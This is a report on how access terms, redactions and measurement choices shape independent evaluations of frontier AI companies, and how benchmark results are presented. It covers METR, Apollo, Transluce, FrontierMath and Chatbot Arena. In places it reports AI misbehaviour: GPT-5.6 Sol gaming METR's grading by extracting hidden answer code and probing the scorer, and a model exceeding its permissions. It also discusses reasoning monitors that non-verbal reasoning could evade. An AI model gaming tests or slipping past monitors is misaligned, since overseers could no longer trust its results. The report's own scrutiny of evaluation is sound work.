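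Evaluators can learn things from a company's internal records that they cannot learn by testing its models. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. METR based this partly on benchmarks, and partly on information about the models' architecture (their internal design) and the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. If the companies had refused to discuss architecture, METR would have had to make a weaker claim.

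A company may have good reasons to withhold information, but an evaluator cannot easily check them. Under its November terms with Apollo Research, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo will struggle to tell whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because it won't see what OpenAI withholds.

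Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. At OpenAI, Apollo has access only to employees the company selects, although it can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who knows about a problem may therefore have to tell their employer that they want to discuss it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in the same report that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages.

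Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, also let it publish what employees tell it only after OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or secondhand claims, but a true account from a single employee might never be published.

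### What an evaluator can publish

The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. As a result, the report omits a number of interesting details without a note. METR says these details supported its main claims, so the full evidence was probably somewhat stronger than what was published.

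About five weeks later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms, which required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about risk, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it considered the work an excellent step forward.

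A company's right to approve a report can affect what it says even if the company never uses that right, because an evaluator may leave out a sentence it expects the company to reject. METR's account gives no sign that this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it shows that METR's later work was not always done on terms as good as those for the Frontier Risk Report.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company the right to withdraw silently instead of a veto. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave this approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew. METR offered this right partly to keep good relations with the companies, and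 without it the pilot might have had fewer participants.

METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, which would again need the companies' cooperation. METR acknowledges that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims that, in its view, it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions.

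Any careful editor would cut a claim that was both weak and beside the point. METR's omissions would bias the report if it kept flattering claims of the same quality, and METR doesn't say in its footnote whether it did. The footnote is good evidence that METR's need for the companies' goodwill influenced its judgement, but not that this changed the main conclusion, which was unflattering to the industry. The lack of comparisons between companies may have harmed readers more, because the report gives little help to a customer or regulator who wants to know which company monitors its agents worst.

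A reader commenting on METR's post argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May 2026. By November, the companies had promised outside evaluation in the White House Accord, and OpenAI presented its new assessments as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR and a few similar groups now have more bargaining power, because a company that has promised independent evaluation needs evaluators the public will believe, but the company still chooses which of them to invite.

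### How the contracts compare

METR has partnered with developers since its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The table compares some of its earlier arrangements with the main ones of 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier METR evaluations, from 2023 | Models and free tokens | Developers had to approve some reports |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | No veto; companies could redact or leave silently |
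| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with exceptions | No veto over findings on risk; METR can publicly question redactions |
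| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Agreed models, records and staff for four months | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Model versions and records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
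| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | The inner workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

OpenAI received a 61-page private report from its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary. Reuters reports that each group sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used an OpenAI device that never left the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

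Publishing all 61 pages could have helped an attacker, or an AI agent, get past OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI also needed the details more than the public did, since only OpenAI could fix the problems. These reasons don't explain why the evaluators couldn't freely disclose that OpenAI had made redactions, because knowing that a passage is missing would rarely help an attacker. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings. METR presumably had OpenAI's consent to say so. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations.

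Anthropic agreed to more open terms with METR, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

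Anthropic seems to have moved towards METR's position during the talks. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

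Anthropic gives different evaluators different rights. Those with a narrow assignment need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Anthropic also plans a middle level, at which evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic may simply want to see how SecureBio handles confidential material. But the offer gives SecureBio an incentive to stay on good terms with the company whose work it is reviewing.

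METR's first assessment after the October announcement came three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose these redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

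METR also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, which sounds broader than "narrowly defined" redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it. The redactions matter more as a result, because other experts might have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead.

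OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

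Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. It will give its complete findings, including those results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

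Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its researchers will analyse models' inner workings mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make the models safer. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a sale could create a conflict of interest, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

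In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would get employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Almost seven weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access they need.

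OpenAI and Transluce already intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the next one. A longer initial contract would reduce the pressure this creates. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot can uncover serious problems but can't show whether a company keeps up its safety practices after the evaluators leave.

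### Why companies want secrecy

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in the November assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' progress. Withholding that information could benefit the public as well as Anthropic, if faster progress elsewhere would leave less time for safety work.

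Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take information to rivals, according to Reuters. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so even scrupulous staff may find it hard to forget what they learned at one company when they assess the other. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures.

Information about a model's architecture can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. METR relied on such information in the Frontier Risk Report, but Anthropic's October terms exclude it because the company considers the risk of leaks high. If a future model could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, monitors that read its written reasoning could miss a harmful plan. An evaluator without information about the model's architecture might not discover that it can reason this way.

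A company could answer that one question without revealing the rest of its design. The Frontier Risk Report suggests this is feasible, because METR was able to publish a conclusion that covered the most capable models at all four companies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

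The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers of leaking information about model architecture to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to communicate with that person. OpenAI fired them a week later. It said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. OpenAI also said it has never dismissed employees for raising concerns, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

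The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. According to the researchers' letter, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

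The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A private channel with disappearing messages is consistent with OpenAI's account, but people also use such messages for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled. The researchers' criticism gave OpenAI a possible motive to remove them, but that doesn't show that OpenAI acted on that motive.

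Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could plausibly make other employees more cautious around evaluators, though nobody has shown this effect. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid the same mistake, so they may decide it is safest to say less. This would matter most where an evaluator depends on employees to point out missing records.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce outside oversight. OpenAI did announce its new agreement with METR the following month, but the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Korbak sees the November programme as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

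### Which terms limit readers most

Readers can allow for missing evidence if the evaluator tells them it is missing, so the most harmful access terms are those that leave no sign in the report. For example, if a company can withdraw without readers being told, the company with the worst findings may be absent from the report. The Frontier Risk Report is therefore better evidence about the four companies it names than about the industry as a whole.

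Approval rights and undisclosed redactions cause a similar problem within a report. If a company can block a conclusion, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the evaluator had none to give. METR reduced this problem by disclosing at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI had a right of approval. Readers of the METR and Redwood summary are in a weaker position. They know that OpenAI received a much longer report, but they can't judge whether the summary represents it fairly.

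Readers can easily see a ban on publishing about internal-only models, but the ban keeps an entire subject out of public reports. Transluce could publish a favourable report on released models while describing serious problems in an unreleased one only in its private version. The public report would be accurate about the models already on sale but would not warn readers about the next one.

Even extensive redactions do less harm when they are disclosed. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers can decide how far to trust METR's judgement, and other researchers know which evidence to ask for.

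Evaluators could also disclose more about their access. Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see whether a company kept refusing to share the same kind of record, even if the records themselves stayed secret.

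## How choices in measurement can favour those who make them

Even an evaluator with good access and full freedom to publish has to turn a model's behaviour into a number. It chooses the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, what counts as a success and which other models to include for comparison. There is often more than one honest way to make these choices, and different ways can produce very different scores. An evaluator who hopes for a particular result can therefore make choices that favour it without falsifying anything, perhaps without noticing.

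### Opposite incentives

Developers want high scores on the abilities they sell, but low scores on dangerous abilities make it easier to release a model. Putting more effort into eliciting the first kind of ability than the second could serve both interests. Suppose a developer spends three months adapting its harness to a coding benchmark and an afternoon on a test of whether the model can help build a biological weapon. Both results are real measurements, but the coding score will be close to the best the model can do, while the weapons score may be far below the model's best.

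For some abilities, OpenAI could want a high score for its advertising and a low one for its risk assessment. Skill at software and research tasks helps sell a coding agent, but under OpenAI's own safety rules, a model with enough of that skill counts as a "Critical" risk because it might speed up AI development.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a reassuringly low score. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, attacked something outside its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. It makes sense to test for a failure that has just happened, but OpenAI had more reason to fix this failure than any other, so other kinds of overreach may not have improved as much.

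The number of runs also affects what a measured failure rate of 0% means. If a model behaves well in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

### Attempts and tasks

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in *k* attempts is

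1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark scores about 10% if it gets one attempt at each. If it gets ten attempts and one success is enough, it scores about 65%. The lower figure is more useful to a customer who will see only one answer, but the higher one matters more for hacking, since an attacker can often keep trying.

But suppose the model always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. It then scores 10% however many attempts it gets. Readers therefore can't convert between single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores without results for each problem.

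The choice of tasks can favour AI systems even when no funder wanted it to. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. This requirement lets Epoch AI test many models without paying mathematicians to read every attempt, but it excludes many important questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may turn out to be especially good at problems that can be checked this way.

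### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and it scores more for finishing levels in fewer moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, which it published on the same day.

ARC Prize got the lower score with its Standard harness, which carries forward any notes the model saves. It got the higher score with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When a game runs long, this second harness condenses the earlier conversation (called compaction) instead of cutting it off.

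| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best in each column, so they come from different effort settings. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

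OpenAI had argued for these features several weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

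OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. It trains and sells its models with both features, so customers learn less about the product from a test without them. ARC Prize, however, wants to know how models from different companies compare when they all use the same simple interface. It now reports both results on its leaderboard and labels them.

OpenAI advises other evaluators to rely on tests that use its preferred settings when comparing models, saying these best match real use of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. This advice is open to question because settings that suit OpenAI's products could put a rival at a disadvantage unless the rival's model also runs with the features its own developer designed.

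OpenAI put Astra's score of 99.9% near the top of its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, called Standard. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. That comparison makes Astra's score look almost thirteen times as high as Sol's. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as high.

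The choice of human baseline also affects how good a model's score seems. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI looked at how many moves people had needed and estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% seems close to human performance when compared with 48%, but far from it when compared with 100%. Both human figures can be correct, because a person can solve a game and still lose points for taking too many moves.

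### How to count cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three estimates of the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

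METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one.

If a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate depends heavily on how the cheating is scored. The table shows that rate under three scoring rules, along with METR's actual estimate for Sol under each.

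| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the loophole also takes skill. Leaving out the cheated tasks would be fair if they were typical, but this left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

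Even evaluators who follow the same rule about cheating can get different results, because they can only apply it to the cheating they detect. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR applied its standard rule rather than inventing one after seeing the results. It also published the other two estimates and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. The figures show how much discretion an evaluator has, but they are not evidence that METR used it to please OpenAI or anyone else.

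The choice of rule can still decide what happens to a model. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The promise would apply to Sol under two of the three rules but not under METR's standard one. If the developer had set the limit at 10 hours instead, the promise would apply under all three.

METR independently concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Since it couldn't rely on the time horizon, it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

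### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematical problems. Epoch AI created it so that models could not repeat solutions from their training data. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and made a deal with OpenAI, which provided money and technical help.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

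Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before announcing its o3 model. On 20 December, OpenAI said that o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. That day Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

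More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many didn't know that an AI company was funding the work. Epoch AI explained the arrangement in January 2025, after a contractor complained online. Epoch AI said that its contract prevented it from publicly naming OpenAI, but that it could have told the mathematicians an AI company was the sponsor.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians. Critics were harsher about OpenAI. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to reveal how it had used the problems.

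OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the test problems. Even without training on a test, a developer that has the answers can run several versions of a model on it and announce the best result, or adjust its harness until the score improves. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either, and an OpenAI employee denied that the problems had guided o3's development at all.

The holdout set could help settle such questions. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen than on equally hard ones whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, this would suggest access had helped. But Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set when it published its explanation. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without an independent test.

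OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI tested the released version and published its results on 18 April. The model scored only about 10%.

The gap seems to exist mainly because the two scores came from different versions of o3. In December, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power on each answer. BusinessGhana describes this score as a likely upper bound and says the released model used less computing power. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Differences in the harness or the set of problems may also have contributed.

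Chen did mention the heavy computing, so his claim could have been accurate. But he compared this score with less than 2% for "all offerings out there", which set a costly internal version of o3 beside models that people could already use. The released o3 still scored about five times that 2%, so OpenAI had made real progress. But a customer who expected the demonstrated performance would have got less than half of it.

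Epoch AI now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data, and to tell contributors about such arrangements before they take part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners' work.

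Epoch AI developed its newer benchmark of unsolved problems independently and owns it outright, which is a change from its earlier terms. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. OpenAI can presumably use the programs to check as many attempts as it likes. Epoch AI's rules don't remove that advantage, but this time readers know about it.

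### Real errors and interested auditors

A company with a stake in a benchmark may also have a good reason to look for mistakes in it. Epoch AI lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. In May of that year, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

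Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while rankings stayed broadly similar. Developers have an interest in such corrections because a model usually loses points for right answers when the answer key is wrong. But the errors were real, and the old scores understated what models could do. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% for o3 both predate the corrections.

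An audit can favour the auditor even if every error it finds is real. If a developer checked only the problems its own model had failed, it would find errors that had lowered its model's score but miss those that had raised it or lowered a rival's. Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark. The similar rankings also suggest that the corrections did not mainly help one company.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

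Visitors to the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and made only one public.

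Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Reporting only the best of several scores can raise a developer's result without improving its model, because every measurement contains some luck. Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it reports only the highest score, it can expect to gain about 6 points with two copies, 15 with ten and 20 with 27.

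Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, an AI company. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest of several scores takes advantage of the margin of error. Willison, a software developer and blogger, similarly thought Arena's first response on social media missed the problem of companies choosing which version to release by its score and leaving the other results unpublished.

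Arena argues more convincingly that the effect is small. New users keep voting after a model's release, so the benefit of a lucky start should gradually fade. By Arena's own analysis, a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this gain would then shrink towards zero. On a standard rating scale, 11 extra points would give a model about 51.6% of the votes against an equally good rival.

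Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a much larger effect, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place they say that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objects that the size of the effect depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. There is good evidence that choosing the best score helps, but it's much less clear how much.

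When the versions really differ, part of the gain may also be genuine. Arena says it is a good thing if private tests help a company find its best model. But the winning version is the one that Arena's voters like most, and it may not be the best for other uses. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely adapted to the style and subjects that are popular on Arena.

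Companies that enter more versions also collect more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and compared them on ArenaHard, a related test. The models won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mixture. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model to judge the answers, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues say that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's, which makes some benefit on the leaderboard likely, but not necessarily one of that size.

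One dispute about the data seems to be mostly about definitions. Arena accused Singh and colleagues of understating the share of open models, saying it was 40.9% and not 8.8%. Their paper gives about 9% for fully open-source models and another 30% for models that are only open-weight. The total, about 39%, is close to Arena's figure.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they had begun to investigate after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. The other researchers came from universities and a nonprofit institute. Arena had a reputation for fairness to protect.

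Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four private versions from Cohere, which they said they had entered for the study. Arena's count included models that handle images, which may explain part of the difference between the two counts.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena promised only to state explicitly that all companies may test several versions, to mark models that had left the leaderboard, and to label some new models' scores provisional. The label would apply when more than 10 versions had been in private testing at the same time, and it would stay until 2,000 more people had voted. Readers can tell from the label that an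 early score may be lucky, but they still can't see how the unreleased versions did.

### Comparing self-reports with independent scores

The o3 case became well known because the two scores differed so much. Journalists have less reason to write about a developer's score when an outsider confirms it, so we can't use a collection of disputes to estimate how often developers' scores are too high, or by how much.

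A fair comparison would cover every score developers published on a set of benchmarks over, say, a year. An outside laboratory would run each model twice, once with the developer's settings and once with the same harness and number of attempts for every model. If it reproduced the developer's score but got a lower one with the common settings, the settings would explain the difference. If it couldn't reproduce the score, the cause might be a mistake, a different version of the model or training on the answers.

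Outsiders could do only part of this with o3, because OpenAI released a different version from the one it demonstrated in December. Doing it for dangerous abilities would be harder still. The sign of a favourable choice would then be an outside score *higher* than the developer's, and to look for one, outsiders would often need a version of the model without its safeguards, which usually only the developer can provide.

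## How advocacy groups turn evidence into ratings

An advocacy group that rates AI companies turns many findings into one grade or label. It chooses the criteria, decides how much each one counts, picks the graders and writes the headline. Its mission can influence all these choices even when every fact in the report is accurate.

Suppose a watchdog scores two companies out of 100. Company A gets 80 for preventing present harms, such as dangerous advice to teenagers, and 30 for planning for extreme risks. Company B gets 55 and 60. If present harms make up 70% of the total, the results are

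A: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65

B: 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 60 = 56.5

If extreme risks make up 70% instead, A falls to 45 and B rises to 58.5. The companies tie when present harms count for about 55%. Facts alone can't settle which weights are right, because the choice depends on which harms you think matter more. But weights can change the order only if each company scores higher than the other in one of the two categories.

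### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. In the latest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

The institute campaigns for limits on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Its largest known donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A gift that large makes an organisation less dependent on AI companies and on its other donors. The institute's policy positions therefore probably explain its choices better than its need for money does.

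Some of those positions appear in the index. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, even if its models are safe.

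Any one indicator has little effect on the overall score, though. The endorsement is one of ten indicators in its domain, and the overall score averages the six domains. If graders weighted the ten indicators equally, raising the endorsement's mark from lowest to highest would add about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

Including a domain on "existential safety" matters more. The domain covers a company's plans and research for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address such plans, but argues that prominent researchers consider them urgent. No company got higher than a D+ in this domain, and six got an F. Without it, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B− and OpenAI's from C to C+, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

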